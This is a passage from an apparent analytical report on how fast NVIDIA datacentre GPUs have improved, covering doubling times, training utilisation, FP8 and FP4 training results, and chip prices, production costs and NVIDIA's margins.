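*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* reports that Jensen Huang, in his keynote at the Computex trade show in 2024, claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 on Blackwell. The first number is for FP16 and the second is for sparse FP4. Sparsity accounts for a factor of two and the shorter format for a factor of four, so dense 16-bit speed increased about 130 times.

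Datasheets also contain plain mistakes. A carbon-footprint summary from NVIDIA lists 600 petaFLOP/s of FP32 performance for a board with eight B200s. The unit should be teraFLOP/s, so the printed figure is a thousand times too high.

Comparing chips by FP32 speed, by contrast, makes progress look slower. FP32 speed rose only fivefold from the V100 to the B200, a doubling time of 3.2 years. The ordinary FP32 units are separate from the tensor cores, and NVIDIA gave much more of each new chip to the tensor cores. The V100 is about 8 times as fast in 16-bit tensor arithmetic as in FP32, the A100 16 times, the H100 15 times and the B200 30 times.

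From the A100 to the H100, FP32 speed rose slightly more than 16-bit speed, so the two measures give similar results. From the H100 to the B200, FP32 speed rose by 12%, while 16-bit speed more than doubled.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) shows the same problem in a wider set of chips. Across 47 machine learning processors, FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. On average, the chips were about 8 times as fast in 16-bit tensor arithmetic as in FP32, a gain that would take about seven years at the FP32 rate. Epoch AI cautions that shorter numbers explain only part of the gain, because tensor cores also use special instructions for multiplying blocks of numbers and move less data.

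### The MIT study of datacentre GPUs

The most detailed evidence on longer trends comes from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a paper by the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers collected specifications for 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025, leaving out combined units such as the GB200. They fitted a steady growth rate to all the chips and then to 18 leading ones, roughly the fastest of each year.

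| Quantity | Doubling time, all 102 chips | Doubling time, leading chips |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| Dense 32-bit speed | 1.67 years | About 1.5 years |
| FP64 speed | 2.05 to 3.79 years | About 2 years |
| Memory size | 3.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Maximum rated power | 15 years | 8.5 years |

The 32-bit result shows much faster growth than the fivefold gain in FP32 above because the researchers count TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic. TF32 is a 19-bit format for tensor cores that NVIDIA introduced with the A100 as a substitute for FP32. Including it raises the A100's 32-bit figure from 19.5 to 156 TFLOP/s.

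FP64, which uses 64 bits, matters for scientific simulation but hardly for AI. The table gives a range for FP64 because chips with many FP64 units improved faster than chips with few. NVIDIA has recently cut FP64 capacity, from 67 TFLOP/s in the H100 to 37 in the B200 and little more than 1 in the B300. It now uses the space for shorter formats, so some of the gain for AI has come from reducing performance that other users need.

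The 16-bit doubling time of 1.43 years is also shorter than the 1.8 years from the V100 to the B200. GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers sensibly used FP32 speed for the older chips, since it was the faster option on them. The trend therefore includes the one-time gains from 16-bit hardware, which NVIDIA added in 2016, and tensor cores, which it added in 2017. Together they raised speed about tenfold.

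Growth was slower after 2017. Measured by release year, 16-bit speed rose 18-fold from the V100 in 2017 to the B200 in 2024, doubling every 1.7 years. The B300 was no faster at 16 bits, so extending the period to 2025 lengthens the doubling time to 1.9 years. Over five years, speed would rise 11-fold at the full trend's doubling time of 1.43 years but sixfold at 1.9 years, so a forecaster who extended the full trend from today could easily overestimate future speeds.

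The study finds growth of 62% a year in 16-bit speed and 51% in 32-bit speed, well above the 36% and 28% that Epoch AI found in a later dataset of 170 devices. The MIT researchers attribute the difference to Epoch AI including many chips that few AI developers use and tracking tensor cores separately from ordinary units. The MIT approach is better for measuring how quickly a laboratory's best option improved, because laboratories did switch to tensor cores, while Epoch AI's separation is better for measuring how fast a given type of circuit improves once it exists.

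AMD's chips also became much faster. In 2017, NVIDIA's best chip had about five times the 16-bit speed of AMD's, but by 2025 AMD's was 12% faster. The MIT researchers doubt that the trends will continue at these rates, because shorter number formats and multiple dies are short-term solutions that may soon bring smaller gains.

### Speed in real training runs

A few public facts about a training run are enough to estimate its utilisation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes, so:

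utilisation = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (chips × peak speed × seconds)

Megatron-Turing NLG, which NVIDIA and Microsoft announced in 2021, is a language model with 530 billion parameters. Training it on 270 billion tokens required about 8.6e23 FLOP. According to NVIDIA, training took eight weeks on 2,048 A100s. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 3.1e24 FLOP in that time, so utilisation was about 28%.

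Developers have published figures for several other runs. The last column multiplies utilisation by the chip's dense 16-bit peak speed.

| Run | Year | Chips | Utilisation | TFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (NVIDIA) | 2019 | One V100 | 30% | 38 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (NVIDIA and Microsoft) | 2021 | 2,048 A100s | About 28% | 87 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | About 6,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips | 46% | 127 |
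| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | About 12,000 A100s | 55% | 172 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | About 16,000 H100s | 38–43% | 376–425 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | About 32,000 H100s | 39% | 386 |

Cotra's original assumption of one-third was reasonable for 2020, if slightly generous. Her 2022 statement that utilisation had risen to around one-half is only partly right. PaLM came close to one-half that year and ByteDance later passed it, but Meta's runs on H100s reached only about 40%, roughly 1.2 times her original assumption rather than the 1.5 times implied by a rise to one-half. The sample is small, and companies may be more willing to publish good results than bad ones.

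The rise in utilisation was modest, apparently because larger clusters offset much of the gain from better software. The 2019 figure is for a single V100, which didn't have to exchange results with other chips. By 2025, Meta was coordinating 32,000 chips that had to exchange results constantly, and still achieved higher utilisation.

Because utilisation varies so much, the gain from a new chip in practice can differ widely from the gain in peak speed. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but Meta's H100s in the Llama 3.1 run were 4.3 to 4.9 times as fast as the A100s that trained Megatron-Turing NLG, and only 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast as ByteDance's A100s. The models and clusters were different too, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the chip.

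Memory bandwidth also limits utilisation. To stay busy, a V100 has to perform about 140 operations for every byte it reads from memory, an A100 about 200 and an H100 about 295. NVIDIA added circuits to the H100 that fetch data while the tensor cores keep working. The B200 needs about 290 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth kept pace with computing speed for the first time in these four generations.

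Part of the gap can never close because NVIDIA calculates peak speed at the chip's highest clock rate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* points out that the chip can sustain this rate only briefly before it exceeds its power limit and has to slow down.

For Blackwell, NVIDIA's datasheet gives only projections, which are weaker evidence than results from a completed run. NVIDIA projects that 32,768 B200s would train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters three times as fast as the same number of H100s. The B200's peak speed is only 2.3 times the H100's, so utilisation would have to be about a third higher. The GB200 is projected to train the model four times as fast as the H100, with 2.5 times the peak speed. The model is a mixture of experts, in which different parts of the network handle different tokens, so the chips have to send each other a lot of data. The GB200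 system helps with this by connecting 72 GPUs through fast direct links.

The advantage disappears in a smaller test. For a model with 25 billion parameters, NVIDIA projects that four Blackwell GPUs will be 2.3 times as fast as four Hopper GPUs, slightly less than the difference in peak speed. Blackwell's higher utilisation therefore seems to depend on large clusters and on models that need a lot of communication between GPUs.

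If we cautiously assume that the B200 reaches about 40% of its peak speed, as Meta's H100s did, it would perform about 900 trillion useful operations per second, roughly 22 times as many as Cotra assumed for a V100.

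## What lower-precision arithmetic added

The comparisons so far count 16-bit operations. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and the B200 is four times as fast in 4-bit as in 16-bit. Whether a forecast of training computation should count this extra speed depends on how well models train at these lower precisions and how much of the speedup real training runs achieve.

### Why shorter numbers are faster

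A chip's memory and internal wiring carry a fixed number of bits per second, so halving the bits in each number lets them deliver twice as many numbers. It also shrinks the arithmetic circuits. The multiplier shrinks the most, because its size is roughly proportional to the square of the number of digits, while the circuits that add up and store the results shrink less. In practice, designers get about twice as many operations per second from the same area of silicon.

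Halving the precision almost exactly doubles speed on the H100, but not every chip gains that much. In Epoch AI's study of 47 processors, the average speedup over FP32 rose from 8 times in 16-bit tensor arithmetic to about 13 times with 8-bit integers and 18 times with 4-bit integers, so each halving multiplied speed by about 1.5. These averages are only roughly comparable because different chips support different formats.

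The faster formats have less range and precision. A floating-point number divides its bits between a sign, an exponent, which sets the range, and a fraction, which sets the precision. A common FP8 version has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. Its largest value is 448, and rounding can change a number by about 6%. FP4 has two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. A 5 rounds to 4 or 6, an error of 20%, and anything below 0.25 in magnitude rounds to zero. The values inside a neural network span many orders of magnitude, far more than FP4 can cover.

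### How training stays accurate

The main remedy is to give each small block of numbers its own scaling factor. Suppose a block contains 0.048, −0.024, 0.011, 0.003 and 0.001. Dividing by 0.008 turns the largest number into 6, the top of the FP4 range, and the others into −3, 1.375, 0.375 and 0.125. After rounding, the block is 6, −3, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying by 0.008 gives 0.048, −0.024, 0.012, 0.004 and 0. Most of the values survive with moderate errors, but the smallest becomes zero. One very large number in the block would cause more of the others to round to zero, so smaller blocks are more accurate.

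Blackwell chips support two such 4-bit formats. MXFP4 uses one factor for every 32 numbers, and the factor must be a power of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, uses one FP8 factor for every 16 numbers and another factor for the whole array. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) illustrates the problem with powers of two using a block whose largest value is 10. A scale of 16 fits every number but leaves the top of the range unused, while a scale of 8 is finer but cuts off everything above 8. NVFP4 avoids most of this waste, but sharing an 8-bit factor among 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, so an NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits.

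Training consists mostly of multiplying long rows of numbers and adding up the products. If the running total is also kept in low precision, small products are lost to rounding. Blackwell's tensor cores therefore multiply in 4 bits but add up the results in FP32. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in FP8 on older chips, it scaled numbers in groups of 128 and moved the partial sums to FP32 at regular intervals, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

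Gradients, the corrections that training applies to a model's parameters, need more protection, because a small error in the same direction at every step adds up. The basic recipe in NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) rounds gradients up or down at random, so that 1.2 becomes 1.5 in 40% of cases and 1 in the rest, which keeps the average correct. For one of the three matrix multiplications in each layer, the recipe also mixes values in groups of 16 to spread out unusually large numbers. It scales the model's weights in squares of 16 by 16, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. When NVIDIA removed any one of these measures from a model with 12 billion parameters, training got worse.

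Some layers do not tolerate 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA recommends keeping about 15% of the network at higher precision, mostly the last layers. Its recipe also leaves the attention calculation in longer formats and keeps the main copy of the parameters in FP32. When NVIDIA used FP4 for every linear layer, its runs diverged: the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, rose instead of falling. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) used an improved recipe, but their model with 8 billion parameters still diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer used FP4. Better rounding alone is therefore probably not enough.

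### Peak speeds in each format

According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, FP8 is twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on both the GB200 and the GB300, while FP4 is four times as fast on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. NVIDIA gives the GB300's peak as 15 petaFLOP/s per GPU in dense FP4. The table lists dense speeds in TFLOP/s for one GPU.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | GB200 | GB300 |
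|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| FP8 | None | 1,979 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| FP4 | None | None | 9,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |

The measured progress since the A100 depends heavily on which formats count:

| Shortest format allowed | A100 to H100 | A100 to B200 | Doubling time, A100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3.2 times | 7.2 times | 1.6 years |
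| FP8 | 6.3 times | 14 times | 1.2 years |
| FP4 | 6.3 times | 29 times | Just under 1 year |

A developer who moves to a shorter number format when changing chips gets these gains. They overstate the improvement in the hardware itself, because each halving of the number length accounts for a factor of two.

### Training runs in FP8 and FP4

DeepSeek was the first to show that a very large model can be trained in FP8. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. To test the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16. The difference in loss stayed below 0.25%, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's work.

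The gain in speed is harder to see. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 340 TFLOP/s per chip, or 17% of the FP8 peak. Meta's H100s ran faster than that on Llama 3.1 in 16-bit arithmetic. FP8 may still have helped DeepSeek a great deal, because its model needed more communication and the H800's links were slower. But using the full FP8 peak as the speed of this run would overstate it almost sixfold.

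NVIDIA published the first long FP4 training run in September 2025, for a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of training, and the gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% at the end. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were almost identical (62.58% and 62.62%), though coding scores were about three points lower. The run can't show how much faster FP4 is because, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it only simulated FP4 by rounding numbers to 4-bit values and then multiplying them in BF16.

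The next runs used real FP4 arithmetic. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, that NVIDIA trained on 25 trillion tokens. Training remained stable, but by the end 7% of the parameters had gradients of exactly zero. In a smaller model, FP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after the same amount of training. The large model still performed well, but the zeros show that some small corrections were being lost.

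NVIDIA went further with a model of 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, this took about 6.6e24 FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) calls it the largest demonstration of stable and accurate training in NVFP4, though the run diverged twice. One divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, occurred because engineers had reduced some gradient sums from FP32 to BF16 to save communication time, which lost small contributions. Restoring FP32 solved the problem.

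The model diverged again at about 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA did not find the cause. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, which is some evidence that FP4 was not responsible, though not conclusive, because the model had already trained mostly in FP4 up to that point. NVIDIA went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, began lowering the learning rate sooner and shortened the planned run.

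The table compares the loss gaps. Lower precision makes the loss higher in every case.

| Run | Format | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | FP8 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | Under 0.25%, on smaller test models |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Simulated FP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1%, then slightly over 1.5%, compared with FP8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 2026 | FP4 | 120 billion (12 billion) | 25 trillion | Under 0.6%, on a smaller test model |
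| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | FP4 | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | Under 0.4%, compared with short BF16 continuations |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 2026 | FP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 2026 | FP4 | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% |

Larger models seem to lose less accuracy, but only the 12-billion-parameter run and the two by Agrusa and colleagues have a complete higher-precision run for comparison. Agrusa and colleagues write that "there is still no definitive solution" to this small loss. They also found that the ranking of different recipes did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are a poor guide to long runs.

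All the large FP4 runs in the table come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. DeepSeek has been more cautious. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company introduces 4-bit weights only after the main training phase, to prepare the model for use, and converts them to FP8 for the training arithmetic.

### How much faster FP4 training is

FP4's peak speed on the B200 and GB200 is four times the 16-bit peak, but the measured gains in training are much smaller. *Quartet II* (2026) reports that complete training steps on a B200 ran 1.48 times as fast as in BF16 for a model with 3.3 billion parameters and 1.68 times as fast for one with 11 billion. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* puts the gain from low-precision formats at up to about 1.6 times.

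Hu found a similar gain with NVIDIA's standard software, and a larger one with specially written code. The tests used Blackwell hardware and a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Version | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed compared with BF16 | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 | 0 |
| NVIDIA's NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 times | 0.87% |
| NVIDIA's NVFP4 | 27,600 | 1.47 times | 1.34% |
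| Hu's MXFP4 | 37,200 | 1.98 times | 2.11% |

Hu's code doubles the speed by combining the rounding, scaling and rearranging of numbers into fewer steps, which reduces memory access. It still reaches only 86% of the chip's 16-bit peak, or at most about 22% of its FP4 peak. The result comes from one researcher and a fairly short run of up to 160 billion tokens, so it is better evidence of what the hardware can do than of what a large laboratory can expect.

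The rest of the speed goes missing because much of a training step is not 4-bit multiplication. If FP4 makes a share *s* of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall gain is:

gain = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/4)

A gain of 1.6 times means *s* is only one-half. Even if matrix multiplication took all the time, keeping 15% of it in 16-bit arithmetic would limit the gain to 2.8 times. The safeguards also take time. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that removing the mixing step and moving the last layers to FP4 raised speed by 21% in a test on one GB200.

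Attention is another obstacle. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports that training became unstable after about 0.1 billion tokens when part of the attention calculation used MXFP4. A version that used FP8 for that part and FP4 elsewhere remained stable, but ran only 1.11 times as fast as BF16.

A developer could close the loss gap by training for longer, but this would offset part of the speed-up. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that ten times the computation lowers loss by 10%. Closing a 1% gap would then take about 24% more computation, reducing a speed-up of 1.6 times to about 1.3. For Hu's fastest MXFP4 version, closing the 2.11% gap would reduce the speed-up from almost 2 times to about 1.25. These estimates are probably too pessimistic for long runs, since NVIDIA found that switching to BF16 near the end of training closes much of the gap.

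If the A100 and B200 reach equal utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a 1.6-times speed-up would raise the B200's gain over the A100 from 7.2 times to about 12 times. This is more realistic for training than the 29 times implied by peak FP4 speed.

Inference, the running of a finished model, benefits more from lower precision than training does, because the weights no longer change, there are no gradients for rounding to distort, and shorter numbers free memory to serve more requests at once. *ReQAT* (2026) reports speeds on a B200 of up to 3.13 times those of BF16, but only 1.8 to 1.9 times when both versions served the same number of requests. These gains affect the cost of using AI, whereas Cotra forecast the cost of training it.

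### Total Processing Performance

Total Processing Performance (TPP) puts different formats on one scale by multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip whose speed doubles each time the number of bits halves has the same TPP in every format. With speeds in TFLOP/s, the H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8, which are the same apart from rounding. The B200 scores 36,000 in 16-bit, FP8 and FP4 arithmetic. This is 7.2 times the A100's TPP, the same as the B200's gain over the A100 in 16-bit speed.

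The GB300 is an exception because its FP4 speed is three times its FP8 speed. Its TPP is 40,000 in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, the same as the GB200's, but 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 in FP4. Epoch AI, which uses TPP to compare the value of chips, rates the GB300 at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB200 at 1.76 times. The GB300's 32% lead over the GB200 comes entirely from its FP4 speed.

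Epoch AI also puts the GB300's performance at roughly 200 times that of the P100 of 2016, which confirms that it used the FP4 score. At 19 TFLOP/s in FP16, the P100 scores 304, so the ratio is 197 with the GB300's FP4 score and 132 with its 16-bit score. If Epoch AI had used the 16-bit or FP8 score, the GB300 would deliver about 1.55 times the H100's performance per dollar, 12% less than the GB200. A developer who trains in those formats therefore gets slightly less arithmetic per dollar from the GB300 than from the GB200, but also more memory.

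TPP is a cautious measure for checking Cotra's forecast because she counted operations regardless of their bit length and expected a gain from 8-bit arithmetic, which TPP leaves out. Counting each FP4 operation as a full operation would overstate progress, because FP4 speeds up training by much less than it raises peak throughput.

### Huang's law

Jensen Huang claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, a doubling every 0.8 years. Without sparsity and lower-precision number formats, the gain is about 130-fold, a doubling every 1.1 years. Huang's older claim of a 25-fold improvement every five years implies the same slower rate.

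Much of that gain came in one step, when tensor cores made the V100 6.6 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as the P100, released a year earlier. The remaining 20-fold gain took seven years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* makes a similar criticism, that mixing number formats nearly doubles the estimated rate of progress. The thousandfold figure correctly compares two advertised speeds, but extending it into a forecast would assume more gains from sparsity and shorter numbers, and another invention like the tensor core.

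### Cotra's factor of two

Cotra's sketch of a 144-fold gain included a factor of 2 from 8-bit arithmetic, which she expected within five to ten years. The H100 added hardware support for FP8 in late 2022, and DeepSeek used it for a large training run about two years later. The sketch did not include 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell added around the time of that run.

Her factor of 2 was too low for peak speed, which shorter formats now multiply by four on the B200 and by six on the GB300. In real training, most measured FP4 speedups are between 1.4 and 2 times, before adjusting for the loss gap. Her factor was therefore about right, or slightly optimistic, for the training speedup so far, most of which came at the early end of her range.

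There is little room to reduce precision further. Only two halvings remain below 4 bits, to 2 bits and then 1, and a 2-bit number can take just four values. Scaling factors would also take up a larger share of storage. With one 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, moving from 4 bits to 2 would cut storage per number from 4.5 bits to 2.5, a 1.8-fold reduction. One more halving seems plausible for inference, but since 4-bit training still depends on 16-bit layers, a forecast for training should probably assume none. Gains are more likely to come from better use of existing FP4 hardware. Raising the typical training speed-up from 1.6 times to the limit of 2.8 would help almost as much as another halving.

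## What the chips cost to buy and how much of that was margin

The B200 is 7.2 times as fast as the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic but costs about three times as much, so a dollar spent on chips buys only about 2.5 times the speed. Part of the higher price covers extra silicon and memory, and part is margin. NVIDIA can cut that margin without any technical progress, but only once.

### Purchase prices

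Most of these chips have no official list price. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data, the last flagship AI product to have one may have been the DGX A100, a server with eight A100s that NVIDIA listed at $199,000 in 2020. Prices now depend on the customer, the size of the order and the date, and NVIDIA sells most chips as parts of larger systems. In March 2024, Jensen Huang said a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. He later clarified that the price would vary because NVIDIA would not sell just the chip, according to Tom's Hardware.

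The figures below come from several kinds of source. Epoch AI collected most of them, including estimates by SemiAnalysis and the bank HSBC.

| Chip | Price per GPU | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2020 | $25,000, including a share of the server | NVIDIA's list price |
| A100, 2023 | About $10,000 | Press and analyst reports |
| H100, 2023 | $24,000, or $34,000 with the server | SemiAnalysis estimate |
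| H100, 2024 | $20,000–23,000 | SemiAnalysis estimate, after price cuts |
| H100, various dates | About $35,000 with the server | Sellers' public listings |
| H100 and H200, average to October 2025 | $25,000 | Huang's sales totals |
| B200, 2024 | $30,000–40,000 | Huang's statement before launch |
| GB200 | $36,000–49,000, as a share of a 72-GPU rack | HSBC and SemiAnalysis estimates |
| GB300 | $42,000, as a share of a rack | HSBC estimate |
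| GB300 | $51,000–55,000, as a share of a rack | Reported purchase by Apple |

The A100's price is the least reliable of these. Epoch AI uses $12,000 for 2022, when the chip was already two years old and the H100 was about to replace it. With an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, speed per dollar rose by a factor of only 1.3 between the two generations. Comparing whole servers, at $25,000 per GPU for the DGX A100 and $34,000 per GPU for an H100 server, gives a factor of 2.3. The first comparison uses prices for an ageing A100 and an H100 in short supply, and the second uses a DGX A100 list price that large customers probably did not pay, so the gain at launch was probably somewhere in between. Comparing the DGX A100's list price per GPU with the price of a bare H100 gives a factor of 2.6, but this is misleading because only the A100 price includes the server.

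For the H100, Epoch AI uses representative prices of $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. For the later years, these are somewhat higher than most reported prices. Huang said in late 2025 that NVIDIA had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but both numbers look rounded. Epoch AI's model of NVIDIA's revenue gives about $126 billion, or closer to $30,000 each. Its representative prices also allow for server parts and for the H200, a version of the H100 with 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. Someone who paid $21,500 for a plain H100 in 2024 got 30% more speed per dollar than the representative price implies.

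Blackwell prices mostly come from dividing the price of a rack by its 72 GPUs, so they include CPUs, cables and switches. To estimate what NVIDIA earns on each GPU, Epoch AI excludes some of that hardware and uses $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200. It adds 10% to 20% for the GB300, mainly because of its larger memory, to get $38,000 to $49,000. Apple's higher price is plausible for a company that buys far fewer AI chips than the big cloud providers.

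*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds that release prices across NVIDIA's datacentre range doubled about every five years. Epoch AI calculates that, after adjusting for inflation, a GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as a P100 did in 2016.

### What the chips cost to make

The best-documented estimate is for the B200. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the cost of the memory and packaging directly. The last two rows below follow from its other assumptions.

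| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (192 GB) | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Two logic dies | About $900 |
| Parts lost in failed packages, power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | About $1,500 |
| Total | $6,400 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips next to the logic dies, which do the arithmetic. The logic dies are cheap. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer, which has room for about 64 of these dies. If 57% of them work, each good die costs about $460.

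Packaging joins the dies and the memory, so when a package fails its tests, NVIDIA loses everything in it. If one package in five fails, the lost dies and memory add about $950 to the cost of each good GPU. Epoch AI is unsure of the failure rate and allows for 5% to 35%. Its range for the total cost of a B200 is $5,700 to $7,300, excluding research, software and networking. Raymond James, a financial firm, independently estimated about $6,000.

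Estimates for the H100 are less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* reports a Raymond James figure of $3,320 and warns that it is unclear how much the analysis covers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the H200 at $3,480. Epoch AI also estimates that the H200's extra memory costs about $1,000, which implies roughly $2,500 for an H100.

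Yole Group's teardown *NVIDIA A100 Ampere GPU* includes a cost analysis, but it is sold commercially, and free estimates for the A100 are hard to find. Component prices allow a rough estimate. If a 7 nm wafer costs about $10,000 and 60% of the dies work, each working die costs about $270. At Epoch AI's later prices, 40 GB of older HBM costs about $540 and packaging about $480. Adding $500 for the board, power delivery and testing brings the total to around $1,800. The 80 GB version would cost about $2,300. Both totals could be off by a few hundred dollars or more.

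| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | About $1,800 | $2,500–3,320 | $6,400 |
| Price | $12,000 (2022) | $30,000 (2023) | $35,000 (middle of Huang's range) |
| Production cost as a share of price | 15% | 8–11% | 18% |
| 16-bit TFLOP/s per $1,000 of production cost | 173 | 298–396 | 352 |
| 16-bit TFLOP/s per $1,000 of price | 26 | 33 | 64 |

The last two rows show different progress. From the A100 to the H100, speed per dollar of production cost roughly doubled, but buyers got only 27% more speed per dollar. From the H100 to the B200, buyers got almost twice as much speed per dollar, while speed per dollar of production cost changed by between -11% and +18%. Most of the buyers' gain in the second step therefore came from a lower margin. NVIDIA made the B200 faster mainly by adding a second die on a similar manufacturing process, which fits the small change in speed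 per dollar of production cost. The B200 would compare better in FP4, which the H100 doesn't support.

### NVIDIA's margin since 2020

Gross margin is the share of the sale price left after production costs. For a single chip, it can only be estimated. The figures above imply about 85% for the A100, 89% to 92% for the H100 and 82% for the B200. SemiAnalysis put the H100's margin above 85% in 2024.

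NVIDIA's reported margin covers the whole company and is lower. The figures for the first three years come from its annual reports. Its financial year ends in late January.

| Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Year to January 2021 | 62.3% |
| Year to January 2022 | 64.9% |
| Year to January 2023 | 56.9% |
| Quarter to October 2023 | 75% (adjusted) |
| Quarter to October 2024 | 74.6% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 72.4% |
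| Quarter to October 2025 | 73.4% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% |
| Quarter to January 2027 | 71–72% (company forecast) |

The fall in the year to January 2023 was temporary, because NVIDIA wrote down unsold inventory. Morningstar reported the jump to 75% in late 2023 and attributed it to NVIDIA's pricing power on GPUs. The margins for the three quarters from 2024 and 2025 are from NVIDIA (2025), the latest margin is from Business Standard's *Nvidia posts 103% revenue growth in Q3, reports $115.8 billion earnings* (2026), and the forecast of 71% to 72% is from Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

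Some of the rise in NVIDIA's margin since 2020 comes from a change in what it sells. Datacentre products brought in about 40% of revenue in the year to January 2021, when gaming cards were a larger business. By October 2026 their share was 93%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If datacentre chips always had higher margins than gaming cards, this shift would have raised the company's margin even if no chip's margin had changed.

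### The H100 and B200 at the A100's margin

If NVIDIA had kept the margin it earned in the A100's time, the newer chips would have been cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on whether we use the company's overall margin or the margin on the chip itself.

NVIDIA's company-wide margin averaged about 64% in the two years to January 2022 and was 75% in late 2023. At a 75% margin, a $30,000 H100 would cost $7,500 to produce. At a 64% margin, the same chip would sell for $7,500 ÷ 0.36, or about $20,800. A second calculation uses each chip's estimated production cost and the A100's estimated margin of 85%. For the H100, it gives a price of $3,320 ÷ 0.15, or about $22,100.

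| | H100 price | H100 TFLOP/s per $1,000 | B200 price | B200 TFLOP/s per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | $30,000 | 33 | $35,000 | 64 |
| At the company's margin in the A100's time | $20,800 | 47 | $25,900 | 87 |
| At the A100's own estimated margin | $22,100 | 45 | $42,700 | 53 |

Both methods suggest that the H100 would have offered 35% to 45% more speed per dollar at the older margin. For the B200, the first method gives a price about a quarter lower, because the company's margin was still well above its 2020–2022 level when the chip went on sale. The second gives a higher price, because the B200's own margin appears to be slightly lower than the A100's was. The second result depends heavily on what the A100 cost to make. If that was $2,300 instead of $1,800, the B200's price at the A100's margin would be $33,400, almost exactly its actual price.

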